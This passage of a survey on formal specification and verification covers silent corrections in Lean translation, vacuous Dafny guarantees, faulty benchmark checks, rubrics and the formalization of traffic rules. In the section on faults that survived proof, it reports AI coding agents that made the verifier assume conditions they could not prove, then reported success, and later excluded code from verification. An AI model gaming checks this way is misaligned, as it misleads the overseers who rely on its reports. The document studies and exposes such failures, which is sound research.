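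Better tools may remove much of the difficulty with large systems. The SysMoBench team is building Specula, an agent specialised in TLA+, and SIGOPS reports that it gets full marks on the current tasks for both recorded steps and expected properties. Results on unfamiliar programs would be more informative, because the same team built the agent and the benchmark.

### Silent corrections

A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so a translator that repairs a mistake hides it from people using formal logic to find mistakes in reasoning. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) altered 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions to make each one wrong. Eight systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and a theorem prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the system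 had changed the step's meaning.

One step assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and reaches a correct conclusion involving the number 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step false. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean, treated x as a real number when it translated the correct version, but as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) when it translated the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the altered theorem is true, and provable, whatever its conclusion.

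All four models that specialise in writing Lean (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) often made silent corrections. Goedel was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think these corrections are a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. The four general models they tested (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) made them much less often.

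The method detects only errors that turn a true statement false or a false one true. A system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every incorrect one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score. The results are therefore a lower limit on how often the translations were wrong.

Silent correction could also affect household rules. Suppose an owner asks a robot never to enter the bedroom and to water the plant there every day. A planner given both rules would report that no plan can satisfy them. But if the language model dropped one rule in translation without telling the owner, the planner would produce a plan, and the owner might not find out until the robot broke that rule.

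### Three failure surfaces

Developers often report that a verifier accepted a certain share of AI-written programs. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this single number hides three separate questions, which they call failure surfaces:

- Surface A is verifier acceptance, or whether the verifier accepts the proof.
- Surface B is specification binding, or whether the program's stated guarantees refer to the specification at all.
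- Surface C is fidelity, or whether the specification captures what the user wanted.

To measure Surface B, they reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software converts it to Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and a standard set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no guarantee about their result, and only 1.9 per cent had a guarantee that referred to a definition in the specification. For most programs, Dafny proved little more than that they would finish without certain errors.

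The 1.9 per cent exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a useful guarantee written directly into the program, such as that the result is twice the input, doesn't count unless it refers to a separate definition. The original method also gave the model an example with no guarantee, so the figure reflects the instructions as well as the model's ability. The team had devised the binding check for its own system after an early audit in which about 27 per cent of the components Dafny had accepted failed it.

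Binding doesn't ensure the specification is right. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a result of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even for the list [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty and colleagues' system now rejects any program without a bound guarantee. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the programs it passed still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, but errors in converting Dafny to Rust could explain some.

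### What each check catches

The simplest vacuity test checks whether anything can meet a specification's assumptions. It would have exposed the theorem about natural numbers with 3ˣ = 5. A related test checks whether any program can meet the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added this test to a benchmark of 2,705 specifications by letting AI agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference program violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

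These tests can't detect a specification that is satisfiable but too weak, like the one for the largest number. They may also find few errors in model-written specifications. The VeriFast study found that only a small fraction of the models' specifications contradicted themselves, and that most of the faulty ones did not compile or lacked the information needed for a proof.

Tests with known answers can expose weak specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each specification had to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. For example, one problem might ask for the first position of 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Counting from zero, the answer is 1, but a specification that only requires a 20 at the chosen position also accepts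 3.

The researchers ran each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from "hacks", which are inputs that competitors design to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent. Three open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, did so for between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent.

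Without the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent. Nearly half of its faulty specifications therefore passed every example of correct behaviour. Many of the errors did not come from failing to understand the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

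Most tasks don't come with hacks, but software can produce wrong answers by altering something correct, which is called mutation. Lahiri describes a method that changes the expected output of a test and checks that the specification rejects the altered output. It found five faulty or mislabelled specifications that human reviewers had missed. Fonseca and colleagues' tool disables parts of the program instead. The results of both methods depend on whether the alterations resemble the mistakes people and models make. A test suite also can't reveal a requirement that none of its tests involves.

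A second language model can read the specification and judge whether it matches the request. Several studies allow a comparison of how many faulty specifications such checks caught:

| Check | What it checked | Faulty specifications caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of correct behaviour only | GPT-5.3 Codex's Verus specifications | about 55% of those the full tests caught |
| GPT-5.3 Codex as judge | its own Verus specifications | 142 of 191 (74%) |
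| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges | Lean statements by another system, Aristotle | 4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using Lean | Lean statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected | 47 of 57 (82%) |

The rows come from different tasks, so they don't show which check is best. They suggest that a model's approval is weak evidence that a specification is correct when safety depends on it, since even the strongest pair missed about one error in six. That pair also flagged 4 of 12 statements that the human majority considered faithful, but Lean confirmed that 2 of those 4 contained real errors.

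False alarms become more of a problem as models improve. Let e be the share of a model's specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that a judge misses, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of rejections that are real errors is then:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

A check might miss 10 per cent of wrong specifications and reject 10 per cent of correct ones. If the model gets 30 per cent of its specifications wrong, 79 per cent of the rejections are real errors. If it gets only 1 per cent wrong, just 8 per cent are, and a reviewer has to read about twelve rejections to find one error. Better models therefore reduce the work of checking by less than their error rates suggest.

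Another check translates the specification back into ordinary language so that a person or a model can compare it with the original request. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists a tool called claimcheck that does this. Back-translation makes a missing condition easier to see, but it can hide differences in what a word means. The faulty matrix theorem would translate back into a sentence about products and inverses that matches the textbook, because the error is in the library's definition of "inverse", which the translation leaves out.

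If several models draft the specification independently, software can try to prove that the drafts are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted Lean statements and proved that 61.7 per cent were equivalent, including 48.9 per cent of the pairs that were written differently. Somebody would have to examine the remaining pairs, because a failed proof doesn't show that two drafts differ. Equivalent drafts can also both be wrong, because two models can make the same mistake. If both write G(s → ¬b) for the bedroom rule, their drafts agree even if the owner only meant to stop the robot from entering.

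### Faults that survived proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives a practical test of how these checks combine in security software. AI agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote encryption and communication software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. A verifier proved 49,280 conditions about the code. For most components, these established only that the program would not fail while running, but for a few they also established that the result was mathematically correct.

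One fault was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. A routine always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. The code satisfied every condition, and the smallest version passed its official tests, but those for the larger versions exposed the fault.

Another was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. Each side computes encryption keys from several values joined in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. No condition covered the order, so the proofs succeeded. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program written by other people, the opening exchange worked because it didn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated successfully, since both would have computed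 the same wrong keys.

The agents also weakened the checks. When one agent couldn't prove some conditions, it added commands that made the verifier assume them, then reported success. Philipp found this on review and banned it. An agent then excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Exclusions can't be banned completely, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be outside the proof. A person therefore has to judge whether each exclusion is justified.

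### Is the user the only judge of intent?

Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. The best way to check one would then be to ask the user good questions. Lahiri describes a system, TiCoder, that generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might show the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and ask whether the result should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates.

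In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. Answering a question about one example is probably easier than reading a formula, which people did badly in the capture-the-flag experiments. However, the study was small and used short programs.

In several of the studies above, the standard for correctness came from a source other than the user. Philipp relied on published standards, official tests and OpenSSH. Agarwal and colleagues used the answers that Codeforces accepts, and the SysMoBench team used recordings of real programs. Lahiri's claim is therefore too strong for tasks where other people have already recorded what they wanted. It holds for new requests and for the parts of a request that nobody has recorded.

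Existing records can also mislead, because a program shows what its programmers built, which may differ from what they intended. *Review SysMoBench* notes that the system a model describes may have bugs, which a matching description would include. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested what happens when a model receives a written requirement together with a program that breaks it. The models wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. When a faulty program wrongly satisfied a specification, it was usually because the model had followed the code instead of the requirement.

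Users are imperfect judges as well. Zhang and colleagues found that 18 of their 227 textbook statements were false as written or had lost necessary context. When three people reviewed the same translations, each pair disagreed on 9 to 24 per cent of them. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes cases that nobody can settle without more context, because the text has several reasonable readings. Four experts spent about eight person-months marking up its examples, all from mathematics, where definitions are more exact than in most other fields.

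For the bedroom rule, only the owner can say whether a robot already in the room should leave when someone falls asleep. A system like TiCoder could find that question if one draft of the rule made the robot leave and another let it stay. If every draft made the same choice, the owner would have to think of the question without help.

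## What happens when a task's success is hard to define?

Most of the specification errors counted so far came from exercises with a known right answer. For a household chore or office work, someone first has to decide what counts as success. Benchmarks, collections of tasks for testing AI systems, provide the best record of these decisions because their makers have to settle which attempts pass. They have used logical goals for simulated chores, and they mostly use programs for work on a computer. Where neither seemed possible, they have used lists of criteria in ordinary language or people who compare two attempts.

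### Household chores as logical goals

*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines 100 household activities for a simulated robot, from packing lunches to polishing silver. Freelancers, who needed no background in logic, wrote the definitions by choosing objects from a catalogue and joining on-screen blocks such as "inside" and "for all". They earned $15 per definition, or roughly $20 to $30 an hour, which implies that each definition took 30 to 45 minutes. At that rate, the 200 definitions, two for each activity, took 100 to 150 hours.

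The goals are short. Applied to a particular scene, they contain between one and 25 basic conditions. For serving hors d'oeuvres, with t for a tray, s for a sausage and c for a cherry, one goal is:

∃t [∀s on(s, t) ∧ ∀c ¬on(c, t)] ∧ ∃t [∀c on(c, t) ∧ ∀s ¬on(s, t)]

The goal for serving hors d'oeuvres is to have one tray with all the sausages and no cherries, and another with all the cherries and no sausages. With two sausages and two cherries, this comes to eight conditions. The sausages start in the oven, but the goal doesn't require them to be cooked. It also doesn't specify where the trays should end up, so a robot could meet it by leaving both on the bathroom floor.

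The editing software prevented many other mistakes. It accepted only well-formed goals that did not contradict themselves, and it tested whether each one was feasible in simulated homes. None of these checks can detect a goal that is too weak.

The format also can't express rules about what happens during a task, such as keeping out of the bedroom while someone sleeps there, because a definition covers only how the scene starts and which final states count as success. Srivastava and colleagues made the tasks less open-ended before the freelancers saw them. They chose activities that they could simulate indoors, and excluded outdoor work, dealings with people or animals, and most work with liquids and soft materials. Where an activity's name was too vague, they added a number, so that "packing lunches" became "packing four lunches".

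The half hour per definition also covers only the last step. The blocks have a meaning because a simulator stores every object's position and temperature, which gives it a perfect labelling function. The simulator took about half a millisecond per step to check a goal, even in a scene with 216 objects, so computation time was negligible.

The vocabulary took far more work. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) extended the collection to 1,000 activities, most of them chosen by asking 1,461 people what they would want a robot to do. Workers first gathered five how-to articles for each activity and matched the objects in them to a dictionary of word meanings, which gave 1,538 types of object. The project added another 1,426 of its own. People and the language model GPT-3 then recorded what can happen to each type. For example, a chicken leg counts as cooked at 74 °C and a squash at 58 °C.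 Further rules specify which ingredients a blender turns into a smoothie and that removing rust takes sandpaper.

Some of this work carries over from one chore to the next. The number of object categories with 3D models rose about fivefold, from 391 to 1,949, while the number of chores rose tenfold. But most objects appear in only a few chores, so a new chore will often need new words.

Even a simple word like "open" can be hard to define. In the first version, a window changed from "not open" to "open" as soon as the robot moved it a crack, which was enough to complete the chore. Li and colleagues therefore gave "open" and "closed" separate definitions, with a gap between them. If a freelancer wrote "not open", the software treated it as "closed". They call this a strong but generally safe assumption, because people seldom write down a condition unless they mean something definite by it.

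Five experienced annotators rated samples of the finished definitions on whether the objects, starting positions and goals made sense, and whether the definition was reasonable. Ratings on these four questions ranged from 4.88 to 4.98 out of 5, but none of the questions covered whether anything was missing. The larger collection has only one definition per activity, so it can't show how often two households would define the same chore differently.

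### Minecraft, with and without a check

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build what they like. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks by whether a program can check for success. For 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, such as crafting a gold pickaxe, a function reads the state of the game and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The researchers produced these tasks from templates by varying the terrain, starting equipment and quantity required. They wrote rewards for partial progress for only a few of the tasks, because such rewards take a lot of work to write.

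The other 1,560 tasks, such as "Build a haunted house with zombie inside", are "creative" and have no such function. The researchers wrote 216 themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had GPT-3 generate 302. Describing an open task in words therefore took very little effort, but some of the descriptions were poor. *MCU* (2023), a later Minecraft benchmark, reports that many of the creative tasks repeat each other and that people could not complete a large number of them. One task is to build a life-sized replica of "your house", though an AI agent has no house to copy.

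Instead of writing a check, Fan and colleagues trained a model on YouTube videos to score how well a clip matches a description. They report that its assessments agreed well with human ones on a subset of tasks. However, the creative tasks in their main experiment were finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet, which are much simpler than building a haunted house. The same model supplied the reward during training and estimated success afterwards, so an agent that learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well.

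The organisers of BASALT, a competition for Minecraft agents, chose tasks for which a reward function is too hard to write down (*Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They used human judges instead. The four tasks are to find a cave, to make a waterfall and photograph it, to pen a pair of animals beside a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. A judge watches videos of two agents, decides which did better, explains why and answers several narrower questions.

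Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published 3,049 of these comparisons, which took 65 paid judges 273 hours. That is about five and a half minutes each:

| Task | Average length of a human attempt | Judging time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 1.0 minute | 5.0 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | 1.4 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Pen two animals | 2.0 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
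| Build a village house | 6.5 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

People took more than six times as long on the house task as on the cave task, and "in the style of the village" is much vaguer than "a cave", yet judging the house took only a quarter longer. So for these tasks, the time needed for human judgment hardly rose as the tasks became more open-ended. The judges also separated the agents clearly. On a common scale, two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best program scored 0.73, and an agent acting at random scored −1.35.

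But every new agent needs more judging. The 17 agents in the data took part in about 359 comparisons each, so an eighteenth would need some 32 hours of judging for the same coverage. Writing a definition in 45 minutes takes less time than nine of these comparisons, and the definition then works for any number of attempts, provided it is right. The judges also need supervision. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), the organisers read the judges' explanations and removed low-quality answers by hand. A comparison also shows only which attempt was better, so both houses may still be bad.

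### Scripts for computer work

When an AI agent edits a spreadsheet or files an expense claim on a computer, it leaves files or database records, so benchmark makers usually check its work with a script. *OSWorld* (2024), a widely used collection of such tasks, has 134 different checking scripts. Its makers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checking the tasks and repairing faulty ones. That is about three hours per script, not counting the time spent writing it.

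The tasks in OSWorld take a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. A single pass-or-fail result gives little information about a task that long, so its scoring scripts check an average of 27 points per task. Where a script can't settle a point, such as whether an email suits its context, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about it. These judgments account for 11.5 per cent of the total score.

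The project doesn't report how long the scripts took to write, but it describes how annotators tested them. Two people complete each task from start to finish, which takes more than three hours at the median task length, before any discussion of the result. Strong AI agents then attempt the task so that reviewers can look for loopholes. For example, one task requires the shortest walking route, but its script checks only the places along the way, so a driving route could pass.

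Some correct answers also fail because they differ in harmless ways from the expected one. If the range of acceptable answers is limited, the benchmark's makers loosen the script. Otherwise they tighten the instruction or drop the task. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the published tasks are only those whose success somebody managed to define. Any cost estimate based on them will be too low for open tasks in general.

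### What audits found in the scripts

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) turns known faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of them, the success check did not reliably show whether an agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill, or could not pass even with it.

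Their clearest example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. Some requests are impossible under the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned empty answers also left it unchanged, and passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The check was vacuous for those tasks, in the first section's sense of the word.

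*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested official checks by running them on work of known quality. For Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, it audited about 43,000 lines of checking code for 82 tasks, an average of more than 500 lines per task, and confirmed faults in 27 of the checks. One task requires the agent to load sales transactions into a database. The check compares five totals but not the customer recorded for each transaction, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every sale to "unknown customer".

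A check can also fail correct work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and an AI system solves one if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem in which a program that draws diagrams of code ignores the types written in that code. The original repair happened to add a function called "get_annotation", and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the problem's description never mentions it. A correct repair that uses any other name fails before the tests can examine what it does.

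SWE-bench shows how much labour it can take to find such faults. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. OpenAI then recommended another collection, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 of the collection's 731 problems as suspect, and five engineers reviewed each of those. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the collection was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Together, the three campaigns took more than 7,300 individual reviews.

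| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that a model often failed | 59.4% with serious faults |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 problems | about 30% broken |
| τ²-bench, successor to τ-bench | 146 tasks | 39% pass an empty or slightly wrong attempt |
| DeepSWE | 106 programming tasks | 34% give full marks to an incomplete solution |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 tasks | 33% pass wrong work or fail right work |
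| Five computer-use benchmarks | 150 "fail" verdicts | 15.3% wrong |

The rates can't be compared directly, because the auditors looked for different faults. Auditors who start from failed attempts, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find checks that are too strict. Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of fault in Agents' Last Exam, and of the 158 suspected faults that remained after review, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Most wrong formulas in the Alloy exercises also allowed too much.

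The last row, from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is weak evidence that closed tasks are easier to check. None of 24 "fail" verdicts was wrong in WorkArena, where scripts compare fields in a company's records, but five of 23 were wrong in WebArena, where scripts often match an answer in words. The samples are small, and WorkArena's true error rate for "fail" verdicts could still be one in ten.

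Language models can write the checking scripts, but so far these scripts often reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues built a system that reads a task and writes a check without seeing a solution. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its verdicts matched the official ones at 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only at 0.55 and 0.47 on two collections of command-line tasks. The researchers had developed the system using tasks from the first two benchmarks, which may explain part of the drop. On Terminal-Bench, where agreement was lowest, the generated checks rejected 89 per cent of deliberately damaged solutions but accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions.

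Using a model instead of a script to judge each attempt introduces new errors. The benchmark MCP-Atlas uses one model to judge all 500 of its tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the same answer twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that they had only reworded. *EnvOS* (2026) cites a comparison from another project, Open Computer, in which fixed scripts agreed with human reviewers better than a model judge did.

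### Rubrics and expert comparison

To grade work such as medical advice or scientific research, benchmark makers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria in ordinary language. Each criterion is worth some points, and a person or a model marks it as met or not met.

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Together, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. A criterion may, for instance, add points for telling someone to call an ambulance or subtract points for leaving out a warning. A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

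PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. Its rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 items, an average of 416 per paper. The researchers wrote the rubrics with help from the papers' authors, and each rubric took an expert several full days. Marking one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the researchers had a language model do it. The model's verdicts on individual items scored 0.83 out of 1 when compared with those of human experts.

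A rubric is not a formal specification. An item such as "the answer explains the risk clearly" has no exact meaning, so a judge has to interpret it every time, and no program can prove that a piece of work satisfies it. The number of things experts thought mattered and the time they needed to list them are still informative, because anyone writing a complete formal definition of success would have to make the same kind of list and then reduce every item to facts that a sensor or program can detect. A complete definition would therefore probably take at least as much work as the rubric. The work that went into a rubric is a poor guide to the work needed for narrow requirements, since a rule that forbids one particular harm can be short even when the rest of the task is vague.

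The difference between ten items and 416 reflects the length of the tasks as well as their openness. Reproducing a paper is a much longer job than answering a health question, and in some respects it is less open-ended, because the paper records what the results should be. Much of the PaperBench rubric resembles a long version of task B.

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing plans, with tasks that take a professional about seven hours on average. For its main results, experts in the occupation compare two pieces of work without a list of criteria and choose the better one, not knowing who or what produced either. Each comparison took over an hour on average, compared with five or six minutes in BASALT, so human judgment takes much more time when the work is long and requires expertise. Experts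 agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. OpenAI, which made GDPval, describes this kind of grading as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

The experts disagreed without using any notation, so better notation would not remove their disagreement. Some of it may come from haste or from pairs of nearly equal quality. The rest reflects different views of what good work is, and anyone writing a formal specification would have to choose between them.

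### Is there a specification to write down?

In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Dodds argues that for most systems the problem is more basic than cost. A formally verified version of GCC, a large compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but researchers know how to make one because they have already verified a smaller compiler. Nobody can say what they would have to prove to verify a web browser. Dodds sees reason to believe that no precise and coherent specification of such a system can be written.

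Dodds lists five features that useful specifications often have. They are mathematically clean and easy to reason about, they describe a system with a clear boundary, the people involved agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, microkernels and cryptographic libraries fit this description, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. On this view, the cost of specifying projects like seL4 is a poor guide to the cost of specifying systems that lack these features.

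The main example is the PDF document format, which is hard to specify even though it has a published standard and many working programs. People blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection, some files are clearly good and some are clearly bad, but for most of them nobody can tell. Galois worked on a formal specification for several years, but Dodds writes that it matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what its authors thought readers should do.

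The evidence is this case and Dodds's experience with clients, who, when asked about unusual situations, often said they had never thought about them. That is thin support for a claim about most systems, although Galois sells formal verification, so the argument runs against its commercial interest. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* makes a related claim, that specifying a messy real application is often harder and takes more text than programming it, but gives no measurements. The seL4 specification was a little over half as long as the code, but a microkernel is one of Dodds's favourable cases.

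Task C does badly on most of the five features. The formula G F o is clean, but "good order" and "the house" are vague, the volunteers in *Housekeep* agreed only moderately, and a new lodger can change what counts as good order. Task C has no specification if a specification must describe something people already agree on.

The household is in a better position than this suggests because it differs from PDF in two ways. First, nobody can order the makers of PDF readers to stop repairing faulty files, but three residents can decide where the medicines go, creating a specification instead of having to discover one. Second, people can recognise success that they can't define. The BASALT judges had no formula for a house in the style of the village, yet they consistently preferred the human players' work. So there may still be a fact about whether a particular room is tidy, even without a definition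 of tidiness.

The PDF collection suggests a way to divide the task. Some states of a house are tidy by anyone's standards, some are a mess by anyone's standards, and the rest are open to dispute. BEHAVIOR-1K treats a window this way, defining "open" and "closed" separately and leaving a gap between them. A household could likewise list things that everyone counts as a mess, such as food on the floor or a blocked doorway. If m means "at least one of these is present", the formula G F ¬m requires the house to be free of them all again and again. This is an ordinary formula about detectable facts, and a planner could work with it. The residents would judge the disputed states themselves.

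How much this saves depends on the size of the disputed part. For PDF, the disputed part was most of the collection. Nobody has measured it for houses, though the disagreements in *Housekeep* about food and medicines suggest that these items make up some of it.

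## What happens when rules for open settings are turned into logic?

Traffic law is a good test of how well logic can express the rules of an open setting. Legislators long ago made many of the decisions that a specification requires, and courts have spent decades settling disputed cases, yet drivers still meet situations that nobody listed. Researchers have formalised parts of traffic law, but *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised rules in the literature.

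### One rule, from statute to formula

In their 2020 paper *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalized nine rules for German motorways. They first collected the relevant law from statutes, an international convention, court decisions and legal commentary. They then rewrote each rule in exact ordinary language that lawyers could check, defined the facts it depends on, and combined those facts into a formula. They used metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL, and their version can also refer to the past.

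The German road traffic regulations require drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly. In shortened notation, the formal rule is:

G((lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut ∧ P ¬cut)) → safe)

"Lane" means that another vehicle is in the same lane, "ahead" that it is in front, "cut" that it is cutting in, and "safe" that the gap exceeds the safe distance. P means "one step earlier", so cut ∧ P ¬cut is true only when a cut-in begins. O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The car must therefore keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, but it has three seconds to restore the gap after one cuts in.

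The formula is short because "safe" stands for a calculation:

d = v²/2a − w²/2b + vt

The car's own speed is v, the speed of the vehicle in front is w, their maximum braking rates are a and b respectively, and the reaction time is t. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 metres per second squared, b to 10.5 and t to 0.3 seconds. When both vehicles are travelling at 130 km/h, the safe distance is about 14 metres, or 39 metres with a reaction time of one second. The rule of thumb for German drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 65 metres.

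According to the ordinary-language version, the car will avoid a collision even if vehicles ahead "suddenly stop", but the formula covers only braking of up to 10.5 metres per second squared. If the vehicle in front hit a stationary lorry and stopped dead, the car behind would need about 76 metres to stop. A lawyer who approved the ordinary-language version might not notice this difference.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first stated the rules in logic, leaving vague terms such as "safe distance" as atomic propositions, then used a proof assistant to replace each term with a verified calculation. The proof can show that a program computes the chosen distance correctly, but not that the reaction time chosen for the calculation is right.

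### What the law leaves open

The statute says "as a rule", which lets a court excuse an unusual case. The formula says "always" and excuses only the cut-in. Its authors also had to decide when a vehicle counts as being in a lane (any overlap is enough) and which vehicles ahead matter (all of them within sensor range). Other rules required similar decisions:

| Idea in the rule | Formal version |
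|---|---|
| Braking abruptly on an empty road | Slowing by more than 2 metres per second, each second |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, at 10 km/h or less |
| Passing a queue on the right only "slightly" faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding the traffic flow | Driving at least 54 km/h below the speed that conditions allow |
| A road wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 metres |

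Together, the nine rules depend on 26 adjustable parameters. A judge can decide whether someone braked abruptly after hearing what happened, but the formal rule needs a number that defines "abruptly" beforehand.

Even this careful work contains a common mistake with "if … then". The printed definition of unnecessary braking is that if the car is slowing down, then one of two further conditions holds. A car that isn't braking at all satisfies this definition, and so counts as braking unnecessarily. The program behind the published results evidently used the intended meaning, because it found that 95 per cent of vehicles obeyed the rule.

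### How often do drivers break the formal rules?

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. They found that 62.9 per cent of the vehicles always kept the safe distance, 77.9 per cent kept to the speed limits, and only 36.6 per cent obeyed every rule tested, even though each recording lasted only several seconds.

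Three of the rules had perfect scores because the situations they govern never arose. No vehicle stopped, reversed or had to make room for an emergency lane. These results are vacuous in the sense used earlier, so they provide little evidence about whether the formulas are right.

The low score for safe distance probably reflects real tailgating, since the chosen reaction time favors the drivers. The speed results are harder to interpret, because a formula that counts 131 km/h as a violation of a 130 km/h limit matches the wording of the law but not how police enforce it. A car that obeyed such formulas exactly would drive differently from most of the traffic around it.

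### Junctions and the choice of abstraction

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, formalises five rules for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, right of way and left turns. Mistakes over priority caused 17.6 per cent of car accidents in Germany in 2019, slightly more than driving too close did. To keep the work manageable, the researchers left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams and police signals. They also assumed that the car has a clear view of the junction.

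The researchers considered 16 kinds of traffic sign, and a driver at each sign may turn left, turn right or go straight on. This gives up to 48 combinations for one car and 2,304 for two. They avoided writing a clause for every pair by giving each car's combination a priority from 0 to 5, so that the car with the higher number goes first. They saved less on turning directions, because two cars have nine possible combinations and the formulas list the relevant ones separately. The published table omits some of them to save space.

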